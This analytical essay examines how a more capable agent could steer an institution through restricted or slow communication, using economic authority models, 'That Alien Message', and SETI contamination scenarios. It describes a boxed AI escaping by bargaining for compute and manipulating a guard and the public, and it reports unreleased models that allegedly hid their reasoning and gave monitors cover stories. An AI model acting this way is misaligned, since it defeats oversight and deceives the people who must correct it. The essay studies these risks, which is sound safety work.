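# How a Far More Capable Agent Could Control an Institution Through Slow or Filtered Communication

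## A capable sender, a weaker receiver and a limited channel

Institutions often act on advice from people who understand the matter better than they do. A ministry relies on its engineers, a board on its managers, and a court on expert witnesses. The institution keeps the right to decide, but the expert supplies most of the information it uses. Economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers have each modeled this arrangement, and they all worry that whoever supplies the messages may end up making the decisions.

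A committee can try to protect itself from a far more capable expert by limiting how the expert communicates. It can insist on yes-or-no answers, take one report a month, or refuse to read anything outside an approved form. These limits may not work, because the committee has to design them against moves it may be unable to foresee. The expert can also limit communication by choosing what the committee hears.

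The sender is the party that knows more or reasons better, and it supplies the messages. The receiver, usually an institution, reads them and makes the decisions. The channel is whatever carries messages between them, including its limits on size, speed and content.

### Four limits that people run together

A channel is narrow if each message carries few bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A smoke alarm is about as narrow as a channel can be, because it either sounds or stays silent. But a narrow channel can still carry frequent messages. An alarm that reported its state every second would send more than 31 million bits in a year.

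A channel is slow if messages are rare or arrive late. A letter sent by sea may run to fifty pages and still take six weeks to arrive. Slowness is relative to how fast each side thinks or acts. Suppose an amateur plays chess against a grandmaster by post, one move a week. Having a week to study each position helps the amateur, but the grandmaster gets the same week. In that week, a sender that thinks a thousand times faster than the receiver gets the equivalent of nineteen years to think. The short story "That Alien Message" is based on this sort of imbalance.

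Restricted output means that the receiver filters the sender's answers and accepts only certain kinds. A barrister does this in cross-examination by insisting on yes or no, and a tax office does it with a form that has no box for explanations. In AI safety, the standard example is the oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Restricted output can still carry a lot of information. For example, a journal that accepts only mathematical proofs may accept one that is four hundred pages long.

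Selective reporting is filtering by the sender. An estate agent, for example, may show buyers only genuine photographs of a house but leave out the nearby motorway. Selective reporting can also happen without bad faith. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the published result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The public therefore got the conclusions about risk without most of what supported them. But METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. Readers could then at least allow for the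 missing evidence, which is harder for a house buyer who has seen only the agent's photographs.

A committee that permits one yes-or-no answer a week has made its channel narrow, slow and restricted, so if something goes wrong, it will have trouble telling which setting to change. A narrow channel also forces selection, since a sender limited to ten words must leave out nearly everything. Unless the receiver has fixed the question beforehand, the sender chooses what to include.

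### Knowing more and reasoning better

A capability gap is a difference in reasoning ability, and showing the weaker party more facts does not close it. A chess grandmaster and an amateur both see every piece on the board, and the amateur still loses. The amateur could even read the grandmaster's notes and not see why a particular move matters. Economists use the term information asymmetry for a difference in what two parties know, which disclosure can remove, at least in principle. For example, a used car's seller may know about an accident that the buyer doesn't, until the seller hands over the repair records.

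Audits, inspections and disclosure duties help when the receiver lacks facts. When the sender also reasons better than the receiver, the receiver needs a way to check conclusions it could not have reached unaided. This is easy for some claims, such as a completed sudoku, which anyone can check in a minute or two, but very hard for others, such as advice on whether to raise interest rates. Standard economic models of advice assume that facts are missing but that both parties are excellent reasoners, so applying their results to an AI that out-thinks its overseers requires some care.

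### Why an institution is not one listener

An institution is harder to manipulate than a single person in some respects and easier in others. Many people read each message, which raises the chance that one of them spots a trick, though the sender may need to persuade only the person who approves the decision. Flattery has no effect on a written rule, but a sender that has read the rule can predict which decision each message will produce and search for one that gets the decision it wants. Because of division of labour, the person who understands a report is seldom the person who acts on it, and every summary on the way up is another narrow channel inside the institution. Slow decisions leave time for checking, but they also give a fast sender time to prepare.

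Extra overseers can weaken oversight. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that when several owners share the benefit of intervening, each gains less from doing so, and that requiring unanimous agreement makes intervention harder still. The paper also notes that, because of deadlines, company directors or outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve whatever arrives.

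### Bits, beliefs and equilibrium

One bit distinguishes two possibilities, ten bits distinguish 1,024, and k bits distinguish 2^k. Thirty-three bits are enough to identify any one person on Earth, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Cutting a message from 33 bits to one therefore removes nearly all of the sender's choices, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much a choice matters. "Approve" or "reject" is one bit whether the application is for a garden shed or a nuclear reactor. The sender can also convey information through timing. If it may send only one fixed word, but at any second within a span of 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes), it can convey ten bits.

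What a message does to the receiver depends on what the receiver believed beforehand. Take a licensing office with 1,000 applications, of which it expects 100 to be unsafe. Its prior, the probability it holds before reading any message, is 10% for each application. A technical adviser flags suspicious ones. The office believes that the adviser flags 90% of the unsafe applications and, by mistake, 20% of the safe ones, which makes 90 correct flags and 180 false alarms. A flagged application is then unsafe with probability 90/270, or one third. That figure is the posterior, the probability the office holds after reading the message, and the rule behind it is Bayes' rule:

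P(unsafe | flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1/3

One bit has more than tripled the office's estimate. If the office blocks anything with more than a 25% chance of being unsafe, it blocks every flagged application.

The result is only as reliable as the 90% and the 20%, which are the office's beliefs about the adviser. Suppose the adviser secretly has a stake in one company and flags its rivals, whose products are no more dangerous than anyone else's. A flag then gives no information about safety, and the correct posterior is the original 10%. The office still computes one third and keeps blocking what the adviser flags, because it is applying Bayes' rule correctly to a false belief about the adviser's strategy.

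Game theorists handle this by asking which strategies would survive if each side anticipated the other's. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the adviser benefits when the office blocks a rival, honest flags and a trusting office are not an equilibrium, because the adviser would gain by adding a few false flags. Meaningless flags and an office that ignores them are an equilibrium, because the adviser gains nothing by changing ignored messages and the office gains nothing by acting on meaningless ones. The adviser then no longer controls the office, but the office would also ignore a true warning. The concept is less reliable when the gap in ability is large, because it assumes that each party can work out a best reply to the other's strategy, and a receiver cannot do so for a strategy it has never thought of.

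### Control without the right to decide

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal (the superior) can always overrule her subordinate, but she doesn't if he is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart, because she might choose something worse.

The model is small enough to run by hand. The principal learns the merits of the available projects with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. If she learns them, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. Before the cost of her own inquiries,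 she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

If B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the principal expects 20 from the cases she understands and 36 from the cases she approves without examining. If she refused everything she had not examined, she would get only the 20. So she approves, and the subordinate in effect decides 72% of the time, although she formally has authority over every decision. If she had the time to raise E to 0.8, his share would fall to 18%. Overload matters so much in the model because it shifts control to the subordinate without any change in the rules.

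The principal behaves sensibly throughout, and that should worry any regulator.

The model assumes that α is above zero, which may not hold for a very capable sender. If the subordinate's favourite projects did harm, with α at −0.5 for example, the same sum would come to −16, and the principal would do better to refuse any project she had not examined. Outside the model, a receiver rarely knows α, and a sender with contrary aims has a strong incentive to make it look high.

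Much then depends on what the receiver can verify. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it instantly and at no cost, and soft if the other party cannot verify it and must treat it as a mere suggestion. A capability gap can turn hard information into soft information. For example, a proof that is hard information for a mathematician is soft for a minister who cannot follow it.

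From here on, control means making the receiver's decisions follow the sender's aims while the receiver keeps its formal authority. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking by explaining the risks doesn't control the patient, who is still pursuing their own aims with better information. One test for control is whether the decision would change if the facts stayed the same but the sender wanted something else. The licensing office's decisions would change, since it blocks whichever companies the adviser wants blocked. Influence can be dishonest even when every statement is true, as the estate agent's photographs show.

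The test is hard to run because control and honest influence leave the same record when the sender's and receiver's aims happen to agree. A ministry that has taken good advice for ten years cannot tell from that record what the adviser would do if their aims diverged.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

AI companies now face a version of this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and the November update, which adds tasks that would take people far longer, showed some capabilities still improving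 exponentially. Newsroom America also reported that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding and fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally difficult, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*; a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. More than two dozen unnamed sources in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. These models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but the sources said some have reported selectively, hiding their reasoning or giving monitors a "cover story" instead. Staff have debated keeping future models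 for internal use only, which would reduce the number of receivers, but the company would still be one of them. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

People limit a channel to prevent something, but the channel must still let something through for the sender to be of any use to the receiver. Every case, whether the sender is an alien civilisation or a government department, therefore raises the question of what the limit stops and what it leaves open.

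## "That Alien Message": a fast civilisation and a slow one

In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans are the clever prisoners of slow alien jailers, and messages between them travel over a very slow channel. The reader sees from the humans' side what a fast mind might do with the time between messages.

### The story

The humans in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes reach Earth in perfect order, although the stars lie at very different distances. Telescopes in high orbit see the changes slightly out of step, so someone must be aiming them at Earth.

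Researchers treat bright and dim as binary digits. After five hours they notice that the sequence begins to repeat, with small changes, at the 16,385th digit. They can therefore treat every 16,384 digits as a row of 512 groups of 32 bits. Stacked into a grid, the rows look like a picture at first, but neighbouring groups resemble each other more along a row than between rows, which an ordinary flat picture would not explain. After 256 rows, about seven weeks, the signal stops.

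After years of work, the humans have two main theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The humans know that a complicated theory can fit old data and still be worthless, so they show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the sequence and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

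Ten years after the first picture, a second one arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. The third picture, another ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate and leads the physicists to make a large revision to their theories. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Thousands of years later, the pictures show tentacled creatures moving objects and making signs, and the humans realise that the creatures are trying to teach them the word "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens are not very bright, that they themselves live in a simulation on an alien computer, and that they should pretend to be stupid. A million years later, the aliens explain how to signal back. The humans then persuade them to grant access to the alien internet, which is a far wider outgoing channel. They take over only through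 this channel, three alien days after first contact.

Alicorn's "Starwink" (2020) retells the story from another point of view, and a forum user called Writer (2024) posted an animated adaptation, *That Alien Message – The Animation*.

### Slow for whom?

Each picture contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. Ten years is about 3.16 × 10^8 seconds, so the average rate is

4,194,304 / (3.16 × 10^8) ≈ 0.013 bits per second

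or one bit every 75 seconds. At that rate a page of plain text would take about three weeks to arrive.

Half a billion years pass for the humans while three days pass for the aliens. The ratio of their speeds is therefore

(5 × 10^8 × 365.25) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10^10

At that ratio, ten years for the humans is about five thousandths of a second for the aliens. The aliens are therefore sending about 190 pictures a second, or roughly 800 million bits, which is the speed of a good broadband connection. The humans spend a million years waiting for a way to reply, but less than nine minutes pass for the aliens.

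By their own clock, the aliens have put a video camera in front of something in a box, with no intention of limiting the channel. The channel is slow only for the humans, and the slowness does not hurt them because they have ten years to think about every frame. If an alien hesitates for one minute before answering a question, the humans have about 116,000 years to prepare for the answer.

Like the week between moves in postal chess, a committee's month between reports is thinking time for the sender too.

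### How much can anyone learn from a few pictures?

Yudkowsky claims that a good enough reasoner can infer a great deal from very little data, and that speed and skill then let it gain control through a slow exchange. Either claim could be true without the other. A prisoner might understand its jailers perfectly and still be unable to influence them, or might persuade them without knowing any of their physics.

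On the first claim, Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. One extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share p of the total probability. With probability p the bit is a 1, which eliminates the other hypotheses, a share of 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is a 0, which eliminates a share of p. The expected loss is

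p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The expected loss of probability reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A single surprising bit can eliminate much more. If p is 0.01 and a 1 arrives, it eliminates 99% of the probability, but that happens only one time in a hundred, and the expected loss is about 2%.

The limit is weak because halving compounds, so twenty bits that each halve the number of remaining hypotheses leave about a millionth of them. The pictures are highly redundant, and Yudkowsky grants that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. But even if only one bit in a thousand conveyed anything new, a single picture would still supply about 4,194 useful bits, enough to pick out one hypothesis among 2^4,194, a number with 1,263 digits. Yudkowsky compares the limit to the bound on a supernova's power output, which exists but is far too high for a fireproof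 suit to offer protection.

Reaching the limit would require Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as each bit comes in. No physical machine could do this. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would fall far short of it, and the humans in the story don't come close.

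The limit is also only the most a reasoner could learn from a bit, and many bits are irrelevant to the question at hand. Yudkowsky concedes this too, since he says a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. Much of the dispute about the first claim depends on that concession.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely. He adds that one frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

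In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal critiques the example, reading it as a claim that Newton's law of gravity would rank near the top of the inferred hypotheses after three frames of the apple.

titotal grants a fair amount. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, a clever observer could work out that it is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would suggest acceleration. But the returns then fall quickly, because once twenty frames have shown the apple speeding up at a constant rate, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A better camera may not help either, since 400 megapixels are no use in a dark room with the lens cap on.

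The difficulty with gravity is that apples hardly show it. Newton's law holds that all masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = G × m² / r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

In ten seconds, the gravitational pull between the apples would move each one by about 1.3 nanometres. titotal gives about a tenth of a nanometre, because that calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but either distance is too small for the webcam to detect. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational force. The webcam would therefore record two apples falling side by side with no visible attraction between them, which on its face is evidence against Newton's theory of gravity.

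To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the observer would have to suppose that an unseen body, 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the frame, lies far outside it. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. General relativity would be even harder to infer. Part of the evidence for it was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found with telescopes over a very long time.

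titotal had also set a trap. The essay invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and then reveals that both came from computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity, so no intelligence could have recovered one from the images.

Yudkowsky's claim can be partly defended, because having a theory "under consideration" is less than believing it. A mind that had explored all of geometry might list general relativity among its candidates before it saw any apple. But then the apple would have contributed nothing. titotal also asks whether the knowledge could be used to achieve anything, and one entry on an enormous list of candidates could not.

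One of titotal's supporting arguments is that anyone simulating an apple would leave relativity out to save effort. A better reply to this is that Solomonoff induction favours theories that are short to state, even if they take a lot of computation, and Einstein's equations are short for a reader who already knows the geometry. That might make general relativity rank higher among the candidate theories, but it wouldn't provide an observation that distinguishes general relativity from its rivals.

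So titotal is right about the apple. The humans in the story are much better placed, because within the first seventy years they have seven pictures, totalling about 29 million bits, as well as all the mathematics and physics of their own world. Their success is still weak evidence, since Yudkowsky wrote the story so that the fifth picture would match their prediction.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of something close to the first claim. The journalist 张 (2026) reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hassabis, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein put forward in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes judging AI systems by whether they can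 rediscover known breakthroughs.

A model with a 1911 cut-off that passed the test would not show that the falling apple is enough, because it could draw on centuries of careful measurement. By then physicists had the laws of electromagnetism, special relativity and the unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but not Einstein's next step. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations. He needed abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis to explain them, and Zahavy thinks present language models cannot do this. If Zahavy is right about Einstein, history gives Yudkowsky's first claim some support, because a human got a very long way from sparse evidence, although that evidence was of the right kind.

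Attempts so far have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) and with the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually imitated the physics prose of its period. The model was small, with 3.3 billion parameters and about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a frontier model would do.

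张 also describes an experiment in which the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The same caution applies here because, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out, the main experiments used a model with 109 million parameters, about 10,000 times fewer than the largest models have.

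Larger models have since become very good at physics calculations. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected research problems with unpublished answers. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that leading models solved about 60% of them in September and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reported that Astra solved 49 out of 50. In several cases Astra rejected the official answer, and the physicist who had set the problem found a mistake.

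虎嗅网 also reported that no AI has yet led a major discovery in quantum gravity, where the instruments needed to observe the relevant effects are far beyond present technology. An AI can produce consistent theories, but nobody can tell which is true. This fits titotal's argument well. The models have advanced quickly on problems that calculation can settle, but they are as stuck as human researchers on problems that require measurement.

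The 1911 test would be hard to run without later knowledge leaking in. 张 reports that another team's model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents carry wrong dates and digital copies contain errors. The British research agency ARIA (2026) asked AI agents to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment, but when the logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read those instead. Limiting a channel carries the same risk, because information can also pass through channels the designer hasn't noticed.

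### From understanding to control

The second claim needs more than inference. For most of the story the capable side only listens, which gives it no control over anyone. The aliens keep what Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority throughout, since they can switch the simulation off, but they lose real authority after they let the capable side answer.

An outgoing channel lets the prisoners run experiments as well as influence the aliens. While they can only watch, they depend on what the camera happens to show, like titotal's observer with the apple. Once they can speak, they can see how the aliens react to what they say and drop the theories of alien psychology that predicted a different reaction. A sender advising an institution can run experiments too if the institution lets it see what became of its earlier advice. Role-played confinement games have tried to explore the separate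 question of whether persuasion through such a channel would work on real people.

In the discussion beneath Writer's animation, titotal called the story fun but "a really bad analogy for AI risk", because the prisoners have a whole universe to compute with and can run real physical experiments. An AI has only the hardware that people provide. titotal expects humanity's combined computing resources to exceed the AI's until it has already taken over part of the world, and reaching that point is much of the difficulty. titotal therefore finds it misleading to imagine an AI with thousands of years to run experiments.

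The story relies heavily on how much thinking time it gives humanity. For most of the half billion years, nine people at a time run the Earth while the rest lie frozen, which comes to about 4.5 billion person-years of work in three alien days. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would get about eight years of thought in three days, so matching the total would take about 550 million such AIs running at once. Even then, each AI would have only eight years for reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Experiments with real systems have measured much smaller differences between how fast AI and people write.

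But the second claim doesn't need a ratio anywhere near 6 × 10^10. Eight years to prepare for a three-day negotiation would be a large advantage in most boardrooms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that the story is a poor analogy, but found it a reasonable aid to intuition about why very superhuman AIs with the wrong aims would threaten humanity's existence if people took no serious countermeasures. Another commenter, mako yass, replied that people shouldn't reason by analogy at all, and that listing the differences doesn't make the analogy a bad one. That seems too generous, because the second claim depends on how much time the sender has and what it can test, and the differences determine both.

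titotal also attacked the step from pictures to psychology. In the animation, as in the original, the humans work out that the aliens probably evolved asexually. titotal thinks that nobody could deduce how a five-dimensional creature reproduces by watching it touch a rock, because far too many kinds of creature could touch a rock in that way. This is the lens cap again. More thinking time does not help if the pictures contain nothing about reproduction.

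titotal's last objection concerns the receivers. Yudkowsky's aliens have apparently never dealt with anything like humanity before. Real AI developers will have met many weaker AIs before a very strong one, and some of those may have misbehaved badly enough to serve as a warning. In titotal's version, the aliens' first message is a threat to delete the universe if anyone touches their internet again. The aliens in the story also have no institution to speak of. Nobody gives a second opinion on whether the prisoners should go online, and no rule requires one. Yudkowsky could answer that the humans deliberately pretend to be stupid, and a receiver cannot learn from a warning that its prisoner takes care not to give. That answer works better against one patient prisoner than against a long series of AIs, each of which would have to keep up the same pretence.

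### Chaos and the need to keep steering

The prisoners' plans also require the aliens to behave as expected. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some systems defeat prediction however clever the predictor is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error δ doubles every d days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

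t = d × log2(Δ / δ)

If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by only about twenty. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Nobody can measure a starting state perfectly, and Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

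The argument barely weakens the first claim, because a system can be chaotic and still obey simple laws that an observer could discover. It matters more for the second claim. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though Heninger and Johnson leave open how far this is true of the whole brain. If some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

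Commenters on the essay replied that control seldom requires that kind of prediction. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path several bounces ahead, but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. People also manipulate each other without modelling anyone's neurons. Other commenters objected that a superintelligence could be far more capable than humans without being omniscient. That is true, and Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human performance.

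One commenter added that steering a chaotic system takes continual correction, and that the effect fades if the influence stops. On this view, someone under the sway of a moderately superhuman AI might recover by spending time away from it. This qualification matters more for slow channels.

The humans in the story can revise their plans while an alien makes up its mind, because they live through thousands of years in every alien second. The sender of a monthly report cannot adjust its message between reports, however fast it thinks. During the month, the committee's members quarrel, read the news and change jobs, and the sender must either predict all of this or write something that works regardless. The delay therefore offers some protection, provided the committee can still change its mind before the next report. If it signs an irrevocable contract because of the first report, the sender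 does not need to influence it any further.

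## A one-way message from space

A civilisation that broadcasts to other stars may have to compose its whole message without ever learning who received it, whereas the sender of a monthly report can find out what happened to the last one. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, note that exchanging messages with a planet 50 light years away, which is close by galactic standards, takes about a century. They also expect that anyone able to contact us would be far more advanced, because human radio is only about a century old and other civilisations have probably had much longer to develop. They conclude that contact would probably go the way the aliens wanted.

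That may be true of aliens who arrive in person, but aliens who only send a message need somebody on Earth to act for them.

### What people do with the message in four stories

In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, British scientists pick up a signal that contains the design of an advanced computer and a program to run on it. The government builds the computer at a military base. The computer gives the scientists instructions for making living cells, and they grow a one-eyed creature. After the computer kills a young woman on the team, it gives instructions for a human embryo, which grows into a copy of her called Andromeda. She designs missiles for the government and an enzyme that heals wounds. By the time the scientists want to stop, the military controls the project, and one of the scientists has to destroy the computer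 with an axe.

The signal travels one way, but the distant sender has persuaded the receivers to build a computer that can observe them and change the instructions it gives them. When a biologist feeds the computer a false report that Andromeda is dead, Andromeda discovers the trick, and the computer takes revenge by corrupting the enzyme's formula.

In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), the message produces a virus instead of an adviser. Astronomers detect a repeating 78-second signal that encodes a sequence of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. Government scientists make the molecule and test it on animals, until a rat bites a researcher. The virus then joins nearly all of humanity into one contented hive mind, which plans to build a giant antenna and send the signal on to other planets. In both stories, people build what the message describes before they understand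 it, but in *Pluribus* the aliens need no further cooperation from humans once the virus exists.

In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists on a secret Pentagon project fail to understand a signal from space and never establish whether it is a message. They use part of it to make a strange substance. Two of them fear that the substance could move a nuclear explosion to a distant target, and they investigate in secret until they find that the explosion's location would be too uncertain for military use. The sender, if there is one, cannot control the scientists because they don't understand the signal, but they still come close to giving their government a new weapon.

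In the astronomer Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), people build a machine without knowing its purpose, and it carries five of them safely to meet the aliens. When they switch it on, they know about as little of the aliens' intentions as Hoyle's scientists did. According to *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), Sagan believed that any species old enough to spend so much energy on signals must be peaceful. This belief is untested, because nobody has yet observed such a species.

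### From a picture on paper to a program

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, turned the fictional worry into a proposal at a conference in 2002. The published version, *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), suggests that astronomers may need to decontaminate signals found in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), much as they might guard against microbes from space. It also discusses an objection that critics have raised ever since, that the peculiarities of our computers would stop any alien code from infecting them.

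Carrigan returned to the subject in 2006. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reported his argument that a message could easily be too large for anyone to see what it was for. Carrigan put a desktop operating system at about one gigabyte and an education through graduate school at one to ten. The sceptic Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, gives Carrigan's assumed data rate as about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, a one-way channel could deliver an operating system in 22 hours and ten gigabytes of schooling in a little over nine days.

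According to *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, NBC News Clone's copy of a 2003 Space.com article, Carrigan thought that people could handle a repeating message of under 100 kilobytes without many precautions. But a short message, though easier to inspect, isn't necessarily safer to act on. A viral genome of 30,000 letters, at two bits a letter, takes up only 7.5 kilobytes, so the message in *Pluribus* would have fallen under Carrigan's threshold.

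*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) divides messages by what it takes to read them. Some need only paper. One example is a puzzle of 1,902,341 bits that an astronomer had published as a decoding challenge. The number factorises as 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven black-and-white pictures of 359 by 757 dots. A reader who notices this can do the rest of the work on a printout. A printed message could not infect anything, but its meaning could still do harm. Hippke and Learned imagine a message that threatens to blow up the sun, which might cause panic whether or not it was true.

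Reading a larger message requires a computer. The sender would probably compress it, and the receiver would then have to run a program supplied by the sender to unpack it. A person working without sleep at one step a second would need nearly 32 years to carry out a billion steps by hand. Hippke and Learned add that even the typesetting language mathematicians use for equations can express any computation, so a message written in something similar would also be code.

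A message is not dangerous just because reading it requires a computer. Programmers could write their own unpacking program from the sender's description and limit its memory and running time. Hippke and Learned claim that nobody could be certain such measures were enough, and they are probably right about a message as long and strange as a galactic library.

### A prison on the Moon

Carrigan had suggested studying suspect messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned challenge this plan with a hypothetical message that opens with a friendly greeting and offers the library in the form of an artificial intelligence, with instructions for running it. In their scenario, a cautious government builds a computer on the Moon, surrounds it with remote-controlled fusion bombs and talks to the AI over a minimal channel. This is a version of the oracle, and they cite research on confining such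 AIs as evidence that the confinement would fail.

The AI in Hippke and Learned's scenario escapes by trading with its captors. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, which seems a fair exchange, and the trading has no obvious stopping point. If the cure takes the form of plans for microscopic robots, the government must decide whether to release machines it does not understand. The AI might also offer a guard a cure for a dying daughter, or complain of terrible pain caused by faults in its box. If word leaked out, some people might campaign for its release, perhaps as a new religion, and Hippke and Learned doubt that a democracy could hold out against a majority of its citizens.

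Nearly all of this depends on conversation. The AI needs to learn that the guard has a daughter and that the public feels sorry for it, and the aliens who wrote the message could not have known either fact.

### Does a small risk become a certainty?

Hippke and Learned then claim that if the AI has any chance above zero of escaping in a single period, it will eventually be free. Whether this follows depends on how the chance changes over time. Let p1 be the chance of escape in the first year, p2 the chance in the second year if it has not escaped already, and so on. The chance of an escape within n years is

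1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

If the chance of escape stays at 1% a year, the total chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it approaches 100% over time. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which never exceeds 2%. The total chance of escape can't exceed that sum, so the AI will probably stay in its box forever. As long as no single year's chance is 100%, escape is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

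An escape that is certain to happen eventually can still be very far off. If the chance of escape in each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, the sum of these chances grows without limit, but so slowly that the AI would need more than 10^29 years to reach a 50% chance of having escaped.

| Chance of escape | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
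| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| 1% in the first year, then halving every year | Just under 2% | Just under 2% | Just under 2% |
| 1% chance that the box has a flaw, which the AI finds in the first year | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row describes a different kind of doubt. An engineer who says that a box has a 1% chance of failing may mean that it will probably never fail but might contain a mistake. In that case, repeating the experiment every year adds no new risk. Hippke and Learned write that nobody can ever exclude human error, which is a reason to think the chance is above zero, but not that it stays the same each year.

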